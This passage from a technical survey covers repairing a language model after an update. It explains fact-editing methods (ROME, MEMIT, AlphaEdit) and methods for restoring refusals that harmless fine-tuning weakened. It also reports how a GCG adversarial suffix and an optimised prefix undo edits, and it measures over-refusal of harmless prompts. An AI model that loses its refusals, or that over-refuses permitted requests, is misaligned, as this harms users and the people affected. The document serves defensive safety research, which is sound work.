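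Wang and colleagues moved an adapter that strengthens refusals from the 3B model to the 8B model. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 36.9% to 20.4%, compared with 28.6% after training an adapter directly on the 8B model. Moving an adapter from the 8B model to the 3B model worked less well than direct training and raised wrongful refusals of harmless prompts from 3.2% to 14.5%.

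Adapters for step-by-step reasoning also transferred, raising one Qwen model's score on multistep arithmetic by 50 points. But up to 28.8% of answers broke the required format, and some models switched language or produced nothing useful. Adapters for commonsense questions and invented facts barely helped, though they had also helped the original models only modestly. Command-V therefore looks better suited to transferring behavior than knowledge.

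The methods have different requirements:

| Method | Same shapes needed | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, PortLLM | Yes | None | Seconds |
| TransFusion | Yes | None | Matching heads and neurons |
| GradFix | Yes | A few labelled examples | Forward and backward passes |
| Theseus | No | Unlabelled inputs | Forward passes; 1 to 2.4 hours in the Qwen tests |
| BiCo | No | Labelled inputs | One forward and backward pass per input; 1 to 2.5 hours |
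| Ariadne | No | Unlabelled inputs | Forward passes; 9 to 22 minutes |
| Command-V | No | 1,030 general prompts | Forward passes, plus conversion during use |

Choosing a multiplier for D usually requires labelled test questions as well.

### Overwriting the new release's improvements

Adding D at full strength leaves Δ intact in the weights, but the new model's abilities may still get worse. In the OLMo results, the second training stage had raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.4% to 65.5%. Adding the oldest difference lowered it to 19.6%, even though that difference came from training on mathematics.

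Rinaldi and colleagues measured the side effects more directly by testing their image models on ImageNet-R, a dataset unrelated to the fine-tuning. The new model scored 68.7%. Simply adding the satellite or house-number difference lowered this by about 16 points, while TransFusion lowered it by less than half a point. Realignment protected the new model's general ability in this case, but it had also transferred little that could do harm.

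The evidence is weaker for language models. The two Llama base models scored within about two points of each other on all five tests in the table above, so we can't tell from those results whether larger improvements would survive. In the language experiments, Lin and colleagues report scores only in the target language, and Khan and colleagues report each patch's effect only on its own task. Anyone using these methods should also test what the new release does better than the old one, and reduce the multiplier on D if those scores fall.

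## Editing single facts back into the updated model

When an update has damaged facts that someone can list, model editing can restore them without the old version's weights. The best-known methods find where a model retrieves facts, then calculate a change to the weights there.

### A feed-forward matrix as a store of facts

The last matrix in a feed-forward module, W, turns a list of numbers k into the module's output v = Wk. In model editing, k is called a key and v a value. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key is the list that reaches W at the last token of "Space Needle". The value carries information about the tower, such as its location.

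One matrix can hold many such key-value pairs. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … returns exactly v₁ for k₁, v₂ for k₂ and so on. The keys in a real model are not all perpendicular, so changing the value for one key also changes the output for similar keys.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which modules matter for recalling facts. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) 1,000 factual prompts and added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored parts of the network's internal state to their undamaged values. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points,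 while attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. This shows where a working model looks up facts, but the damage from an update may be elsewhere. An edit doesn't need to reverse that damage at its source, as long as its output lets later layers produce the right answer.

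### ROME: one fact in one matrix

Meng and Bau's team named their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It has three steps:

1. **Calculate the key, k\*.** Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short pieces of random text, and average the keys at the last token of the name.
2. **Find the value, v\*.** Use gradient descent to search for a module output that makes the wanted answer as probable as possible. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that it still describes a tower.
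3. **Change the matrix** so that k\* retrieves v\*.

ROME is training-free only in part because of the second step. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains models, although here it adjusts one vector and no weights. The third step is a formula:

W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- **W** is the matrix before the edit.
- **v\* − Wk\*** is the wanted output minus the current one.
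- **C** is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records how heavily other keys use each direction, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- **ᵀ** turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of the same row.
- **The denominator** is a single number that scales the change so that W(new)k\* equals v\* exactly.

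Of all the changes that achieve this, ROME's has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for the sampled keys.

Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and k\* is (1, 1). The current output is (2, 1). Gradient descent has found that v\* should be (2, 3.5), so the difference is (0, 2.5). The sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, which gives C the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Then:

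- C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)
- the denominator = 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25
- Λ = (0, 2.5) / 1.25 = (0, 2)
- the change has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 2)
- W(new) has rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 3)

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 3.5), as intended. It also changes the output for the common key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5), and the output for the rare key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, 3). Without C, both outputs would have changed by 1.25, rather than by 0.5 and 2. ROME therefore shifts the side effects towards keys that are rare in the sample, which may leave facts about unusual subjects less protected.

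### MEMIT: many facts in one batch

Repairing a list of facts with ROME means changing the same matrix over and over. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one change for the whole list:

change = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of R are the differences between the wanted and current outputs. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a setting λ (typically 15,000) that controls how strongly MEMIT preserves existing associations.

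MEMIT balances new associations against old ones, so it doesn't meet each target exactly. With the same numbers as before and C₀ equal to C, it would move the output for (1, 1) by only 1.39 of the required 2.5, but it would also move the output for (1, 0) less, by 0.28 instead of 0.5.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required difference. MEMIT then runs the model again and has layer 4 supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies all that remains.

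After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones. With ROME, which made the edits one after another, it scored 21.0% and 19.6%. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, or nearly three seconds per fact, partly because it searched for the target values one at a time. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports 3.6 hours for the same number of edits to a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision, with up to 25 gradient steps per fact.

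### AlphaEdit: shielding other keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, go further and allow changes only in directions that other keys hardly use. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and split K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a strength. If the columns of U are the directions with almost no strength, then P = UUᵀ is a projection that removes everything outside those directions. Multiplying a change by P stops it from affecting the sampled keys. The edit is:

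change = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

In the two-by-two example, protecting the key (1, 0) gives P the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so an edit can alter only the second column of W. Ignoring the limit on size, adding 2.5 to the bottom-right weight produces the wanted output for (1, 1) without changing the output for (1, 0). However, no edit can change the output for (1, 0) while that key is protected, and protecting more directions leaves less room for new facts.

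The shield is exact only in theory. Strengths are rarely zero in a real model, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero. The sample also can't include every fact stored in the model.

The experiments applied 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. CounterFact, one of the two test sets, replaces true facts with false ones and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the original, so a score near 50% is no better than chance.

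| Llama 3 8B | New answer preferred (CounterFact) | Neighbouring facts kept (CounterFact) | Accuracy on edited questions (ZsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods, but the score for neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points. How poorly MEMIT performs depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6% on CounterFact and 94.9% on ZsRE after the same number of edits.

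### Using edits to repair an update

No published study appears to have used ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit to restore facts that an update damaged. The case for doing so rests on general editing experiments, which insert false facts or correct errors that a model already had. From these, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **List the lost facts.** Run both versions on questions with known answers and keep the negative flips. Ask each question in several ways, and drop those where only the format of the answer changed.
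2. **Choose the targets.** Use a trusted source, or the old version's answers after checking them. Some old answers may be out of date, and the update may have been right to replace them.
3. **Write each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer.** MEMIT treats "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts, so a repair may need both.
4. **Edit the whole list in one batch,** with keys and C₀ calculated from the updated version. Keep a copy of the original matrices.
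5. **Test the result** on rephrased questions, related facts, unrelated facts and general ability, including whatever the update improved.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, recommend treating edits like any other change to a live system, with minimum scores for release, a gradual rollout, monitoring and a way to reverse the edit. Reversing an edit is simple with the saved matrices.

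Restoring lost facts has some advantages over the usual editing experiments, which insert false ones. The facts to restore are known in advance, so a long series of separate edits is unnecessary. The restored answers should also fit what the model knows about the same subjects, whereas a false fact contradicts it. Finally, editing should avoid the kind of mismatch that apparently made resetting token embeddings harmful in the experiments by Han and colleagues. ROME and MEMIT search for the target value inside the updated model, so the result suits that model's later layers.

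Editing facts one at a time is less attractive when a single shared change has hidden many of them. Palit and colleagues subtracted a single direction, which requires no list of facts. This lowered accuracy on the new facts, so the direction also carried part of what the model had just learned.

### Success when the model writes freely

Older papers report success rates close to 100%, but mostly from tests that help the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested six methods on questions from three standard collections, using only those the model had answered wrongly and making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. This setup is about the closest in the editing literature to a repair.

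In the older style of test, accuracy averaged about 96%. When Llama 2 7B wrote its own answers and another language model graded them, it was 38.5%. That average includes two methods that almost never or seldom worked in this test, so it understates ROME and MEMIT:

| Model | Method | Older test | Free writing | Free writing, question rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
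| Llama 2 7B Chat | MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 84.5% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 85.0% | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

Two features of the older test account for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, which means that when the test checks the second token of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", it supplies the correct first token even if the model would have written something else, so one mistake can't lead to others. Second, the test ignores everything after the length of the correct answer, although edited models often went on to repeat the name or add something false. In a test of ROME on Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 78.3% when answers were cut at the correct length and 55.6% when the model generated text until it produced a stop token.

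Some of that loss may not matter in a product that shows only the first few words of an answer. But even under good conditions, a single edit restores a fact only a little more than half the time, and less often if the user words the question differently. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains on one fact at a time, did about as well as ROME and MEMIT, at 56% to 61%.

### Damage from many edits

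*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two stages of damage as edits accumulate. At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and other facts. Then it abruptly stops working. With ROME, a single edit sometimes causes this abrupt failure. The gradual stage lasts much longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

Yang and colleagues measured the damage by having the edited models write answers freely. After 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and those edited with MEMIT answered at most 0.2%. Models edited with either method kept at most 2.8% of their answers to unrelated questions. Models edited with FT-M still answered between 23% and 53% of the edited questions correctly.

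MEMIT works best when it makes all its edits in one batch, which a repair would allow. Even then, neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% success on 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. Splitting the edits into several batches risks losing the earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five batches of 20, success on the first batch dropped sharply as they made later edits.

AlphaEdit was designed to address this problem. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested how far its protection extends. They confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer on CounterFact.

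| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All four models performed at chance level after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions had filled up. That doesn't explain how GPT-J returned to 97.8% after 5,000 more edits, and they leave open whether this was a real recovery or an evaluation error. The damage to general ability is clearer. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. GPT-J declined much less.

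Suresh and Hariharan's most worrying result was that after only 2,000 edits, the models produced incoherent text even though their CounterFact scores matched those in the original paper. A fault in the text-generation code was partly responsible, but replacing that code did not make the models coherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the editing itself or another fault caused the remaining incoherence. Anyone who edits a model should read some of its answers as well as check probabilities.

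The model's design also matters. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 3B (99.8%) but not on Gemma 2 2B (45.3%), possibly because Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward module before adding it to the token's list of numbers. AlphaEdit also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but Phi-3 scored 46.4% before any edits. A working model should strongly prefer the true answers, so the test was probably at fault.

Newer methods often keep edits out of the main weights. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores edits in copies of a feed-forward matrix, and a routing rule selects either a copy or the original for each input. The system monitors errors, deletes the copy with the highest error rate and retrains a replacement on the failed examples. It merges edits with a weighted form of TIES. The paper reports gains of 10% to 30% in editing accuracy across several model families. Unlike a one-time change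 to the weights, REPAIR requires training and extra components while the model runs.

### Related and unrelated facts

Editing a fact often fails to change a model's answers to questions that depend on it, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. For example, a model that has relearned who someone's spouse is may still name the wrong mother-in-law. The same paper found that after fine-tuning on a changed fact, a model could write the new answer but judge both the old and new answers correct. Asking an edited model to confirm or reject statements of each would reveal this kind of conflict.

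The usual tests of whether an edit preserves unrelated facts are weak. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 2,000 questions used to check whether ZsRE edits leave other knowledge intact. Before any editing, the model's answers were consistent with the official ones only 33% of the time, and the test can't detect the loss of facts the model never had.

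Teacher forcing distorts this test too. On the questions that the model got wrong, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly, because the first words of a name often make the rest easy to predict. This makes it less reassuring that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J lowered accuracy on unrelated facts only from 27.0% to 26.6%, since a model that starts at 27% has few correct answers to lose.

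Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with itself before the edit. For each unrelated question, they measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens have changed. This comparison needs no reference answers, and anyone making a repair has both models available. A repair also needs ordinary accuracy tests, because the comparison does not show whether a change is an improvement.

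### Merging the edited model with its original

Averaging can undo some of the damage that editing causes. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the feed-forward module in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts. They trained on each fact for several steps in a row, stopping early once the error was low. They then kept only the largest weight changes, scaled them down and added them to the original model.

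| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Edited facts, rephrased | | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 79.6% | 41.6% | 68.4% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 72.6% | 58.8% | 78.1% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 37.9% | 26.6% | 34.3% |

Merging recovered about 70% of the loss on the exams and the logic questions, with a small drop in edit success. But the exam result is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the score as 79.0% before merging and 79.4% after, which would mean there was almost no loss to recover. The drop in edit success was larger on a set of false facts about people and places, where merging reduced it from 99.1% to 84.0%.

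This experiment used fine-tuning in its first stage, so it does not show that merging would undo damage from ROME or MEMIT edits. Averaging a ROME-edited matrix with the unedited one would only shrink the edit. If the edited model's share is 0.8, the matrix's output for the subject moves 80% of the way to its target, which may not be enough to change the answer. In a repair, the "original" to merge with is the updated version just before the edits, because merging with the old version would also remove part of the update.

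### Pre-edit answers can come back

An edit that passes every test may only hide the previous answer. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* without changing the edited weights. They trained a prefix, a series of 16 artificial input vectors placed before the question, to make an edited model return to its earlier answers. They used 1,000 edited facts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

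Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the prefix restored the model's original top prediction for 80.07% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which a user could type, restored 49.0%. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix changed the keys, which shrank the edit's contribution to the edited layers by 64% to 87%. The contribution shrank just as much for facts that the prefix did not restore, so the shrinkage can't fully explain why the others were restored.

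*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that Ali Holmov and colleagues reversed over 70% of the ROME and MEMIT edits they had not used to find the mask by masking less than 10% of the edited weights.

The updated version's wrong answer may therefore remain in the model after a repair and reappear with unusual prompts. The risk is probably smaller than 80% suggests, because Baser and colleagues optimised their prefix to undo edits, which ordinary users don't do. Their edits also replaced true answers with false ones, so the prefix was restoring true answers. It raised recall in unedited models too, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average, so it seems to work partly by helping models recall true facts in general. A repair replaces a false answer with a true one, so such a prefix might support the edit. Nobody appears to have tested this.

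### Why editing does not restore a skill

An edit needs a subject as the key and a fixed answer as the value. The question "Who was Grete Stern's husband?" has both. "What is 347 × 582?" can be put in the same form, with "347 × 582" as the subject and 201,954 as the answer, but storing that product does not teach the model what 348 × 582 is. Covering all three-digit multiplication this way would take one edit for each of the 810,000 ordered pairs, and the largest experiments above stopped at 10,000 edits.

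Arithmetic is a procedure that a model applies to numbers it may never have seen together, and a word problem also requires it to decide which operations to use. Meng and Sen Sharma's team state that MEMIT does not cover mathematical, linguistic or procedural knowledge, or reasoning about space and time. When medical training ruined the Qwen model's arithmetic, there was no list of facts to edit. Averaging and singular-value filtering could repair the arithmetic because they act on the whole update.

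## Restoring refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help writing malware. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training can weaken these refusals even when none of the new examples is harmful. They also compiled HEx-PHI, a test of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, which most of the later studies use.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

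The usual measure is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attempt to trick the model. It is called the harm rate below.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Its harm rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection, since a version first trained on about 10,000 refusals still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

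These conditions were harsh, since the same 100 examples also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop few developers would accept. With LoRA, the harm rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

Larger models can lose refusals too. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training raised the harmful score of s1.1-32B from 16.7 to 60.4. Harmon and colleagues found that s1.1 models forgot less than 8% of ordinary test items, so a model can keep most of its knowledge while losing many of its refusals. Safety training can restore the refusals, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by about 15 points in two other reasoning models.

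The damaged models seem to keep the ability to refuse. After training on 100 harmless examples had raised a model's harm rate, Guo and colleagues returned it to 0% with only ten safety examples. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the harm rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. Neither result shows that the models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would also have a low harm rate.

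Guo and colleagues argue that refusal fails in the last layers. In one experiment, they replaced the last layer's output at the first answer token with the undamaged model's output, which restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. This result was almost guaranteed because only the output head comes after the last layer, and it doesn't show that copying the last layer's weights would repair the model.

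### Why safety needs two measures

A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero but is useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. XSTest, a common test of this, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a by-product of safety training. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to refuse in response to harmless wording in the harmful training requests, as well as to the harmful content. Restoring an old model's refusals may also restore its over-refusal.

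### Averaging with the old version

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested whether plain weight averaging can restore safety lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on four harmless tasks: reasoning, medical advice, programming and calling software tools. They trained each model with LoRA three times, using different random seeds, and averaged the weights of each result with those of the original model. They then checked the responses with WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful answers.

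Each cell in the table gives the old version, the updated version and the average. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers, from 0 to 100. The other scores are accuracies.

| Model and task | Task score | Harm rate on HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama, medical | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1 |
| Llama, programming | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3 |
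| Llama, tool use | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 9.1 / 17.9 / 12.3 |
| Qwen, medical | 52.7 / 57.5 / 57.2 | 9.1 / 12.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen, programming | 85.9 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 9.1 / 8.0 / 7.9 |
| Qwen, tool use | 93.6 / 93.7 / 94.9 | 9.1 / 8.1 / 9.4 |

Across the twelve combinations of model and task, including Gemma's four, averaging lowered the harm rate in ten and raised the task score in nine. It removed 92% of the added harm in the Llama model trained on medical data, which was the best case, 54% in the Llama model trained on reasoning, and 39% in the Qwen model trained on medical data. Averaging reduced the damage with almost no loss of performance on the trained task, but seldom returned a model to its original level of safety.

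Farn and colleagues tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose the one with the best validation score on the trained task. They did not use safety scores to choose, so the drop in harm does not come from picking the safest of nine models. But choosing by task score can also miss much safer settings. When they chose α the same way for SLERP and DARE, the medical Llama had harm rates of 24.3% and 23.4%, against 4.1% with plain averaging, and the task scores were nearly identical. SLERP and plain averaging usually produce almost the same model at the same α, so the chosen values probably differed. For a model with weakened refusals, the validation data used to choose α should include harmful requests, and also harmless ones to measure over-refusal, since Farn and colleagues do not report it.

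### Filtering the update

Abro and Tahir measured both kinds of error for DG-Hard, which keeps only the strongest directions of the weight difference. They tested six of their 14 fine-tuned models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the percentages for the old, updated and repaired versions, in that order. The goal is high refusal of harmful requests with low over-refusal.

| Model and training task | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
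|---|---|---|
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 / 75.5 / 84.0 | 8.0 / 3.6 / 5.6 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 / 84.5 / 87.5 | 7.6 / 4.4 / 6.8 |
| Llama, medical exams | 87.5 / 79.0 / 84.0 | 7.6 / 4.0 / 5.2 |
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 / 81.0 / 94.5 | 2.8 / 0.8 / 1.2 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 / 100.0 / 97.0 | 2.8 / 15.6 / 4.0 |
| Qwen, medical exams | 95.0 / 99.5 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 4.4 / 1.2 |

Fine-tuning made all three Llama models less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. DG-Hard partly reversed both changes. In the model fine-tuned on Winogrande, it restored 68% of the lost refusals of harmful requests and 45% of the lost refusals of harmless ones. It also restored a larger share of the useful refusals than of the mistaken ones in the other two models, so it did more than make the models refuse more often in general.

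The repair did less to reduce the severity of harmful answers. On StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, the Llama model fine-tuned on Winogrande scored 0.048 before fine-tuning, 0.140 after it and 0.093 after the repair, so the repair reversed about half of the increase.

Fine-tuning on WikiQA instead made the Qwen model refuse too much. It refused every harmful request, but also 15.6% of the safe ones. DG-Hard removed most of this over-refusal. It also removed the three-point gain in refusing harmful requests, but this is probably a good trade for most uses.

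The medical Qwen model is the clearest failure. Fine-tuning had raised its refusal of harmful requests from 95.0% to 99.5%, but the repair lowered it to 91.5%. Over-refusal also fell below its level in both the original and fine-tuned models, so the repaired model was more permissive than either. DG-Hard largely restored this model's arithmetic, and capability tests alone would have missed the change in refusals.

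Some of the smaller differences are noise. The old Qwen model is the same in all three rows, yet its refusal score varies from 95.0% to 97.0%. Its StrongREJECT score varies from 0.008 to 0.016, a range that covers all the changes that fine-tuning and repair made to Qwen on that test. Abro and Tahir give no safety scores for averaging, so we can't tell which of the two methods restores refusals better.

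### Restoring only the safety-related parts

If refusals depend on a small part of the network, a repair could change only that part and keep the rest of the update. Researchers disagree about whether refusals are that localized, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews the evidence. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in each of 13 open models, while others place safety in a band of middle layers or in about 5% of the neurons. Several later studies find multiple directions or a more distributed pattern.

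#### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved away from safe behaviour. The method is for LoRA updates and needs two extra models. One is the base model from before safety training. The other is a "safe" model, which the user makes by fine-tuning the original chat model on 100 to 2,500 safety examples. The method then works layer by layer:

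1. Subtract the base weights from the original chat model's weights. The difference, V, represents what instruction and safety training changed.
2. Multiply the LoRA change D by VVᵀ, which keeps mainly the part of D that lies in V's output directions.
3. Compare the result with D by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, average D with the safe model's change. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

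The table shows results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy, then the harm rate on DirectHarm, another set of harmful requests, both in percent. "Averaging" is Djuhera and colleagues' version of the method from Farn and colleagues.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaging | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
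| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE did better than averaging on both measures in all four models. But three of the repaired models were safer than the originals, so the method restores the original safety behaviour and also adds new safety training through the safe model. This makes it less of a training-free repair. It also makes the comparison with averaging uneven, because averaging uses no safety examples.

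These scores also don't measure over-refusal. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied SafeMERGE to five other fine-tuned models and gave each 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The share of instructions wrongly refused rose by 11 to 19 percentage points. They were testing SafeMERGE as a competitor to their own method and may not have found its best settings, but an increase that large would make most products noticeably worse.

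#### SPECTRA

Their own method, SPECTRA, strengthens one direction in the updated model and copies no weights. It has three steps:

1. Run the old version on harmful and harmless requests and subtract the average activations of the two groups. The result, r, is the refusal direction. Many layers and token positions supply candidates, and the best is the one that most suppresses refusals when removed and most induces them when added.
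2. Run the updated version on harmful requests and find the directions that a module's outputs use most. Π is the projection that keeps only these directions.
3. Change the module's matrix to W + α r rᵀΠW, where α sets the strength of the edit.

An output h then becomes h + α(rᵀΠh)r. Suppose r has length 1, α is 0.5, and Π keeps the whole signal. If a harmful request produces an output of 2 along r, the edit raises it to 3, while a harmless request's output of 0.1 rises only to 0.15. The edit amplifies a signal that the module already produces, so it can't help a model that has lost that signal.

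Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. GCG is an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The third column is for harmful requests from each model's own field.

| Model | Harm rate under GCG (%) | Harm rate in own field (%) | Change in false refusals, SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SafeMERGE |
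|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31 to 6 | 28.8 to 11.6 | +0.2 | +14.4 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 to 43 | 17.0 to 6.5 | −0.8 | +19.1 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 to 47 | 8.5 to 7.1 | +0.1 | +13.7 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36 to 0 | 20.0 to 5.4 | +0.3 | +11.2 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66 to 1 | 71.8 to 7.0 | +1.3 | +16.4 |

Scores on medical, legal and financial tests changed by at most 3.3 points. The largest loss on general tests was in the financial Gemma model, whose BoolQ score fell from 91.0% to 86.0%. Much lower harm rates and few false refusals make this the most promising selective method so far, although Chhabra and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model. Alpaca instructions also rarely look dangerous, so they are an easier test of over-refusal than XSTest. The main comparison has no scores for the original chat models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is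 restored safety and how much is safety the original models never had.

Copying the old layer back might not have worked in the medical Llama model. They measured the signal along the refusal direction at the edited layer and found it about a quarter weaker than in the old version. Almost none of the loss came from changes to that layer's own weights. The layer was receiving different inputs from earlier layers, so putting the old one back would have restored very little of the signal.

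#### Single neurons

*NLSR* (2024) copies individual neurons. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as building an extra-safe reference model by exaggerating the effect of safety training, finding the neurons that matter most for safety, and replacing those that differ most between the reference and the fine-tuned model. NLSR cut the harmful score to a third or less of its earlier value, but performance on other tasks could rise, fall or stay the same. *NeST* (2026), which has results for 14 models, also selects safety neurons but trains them, so it is a less compute-intensive form of retraining.

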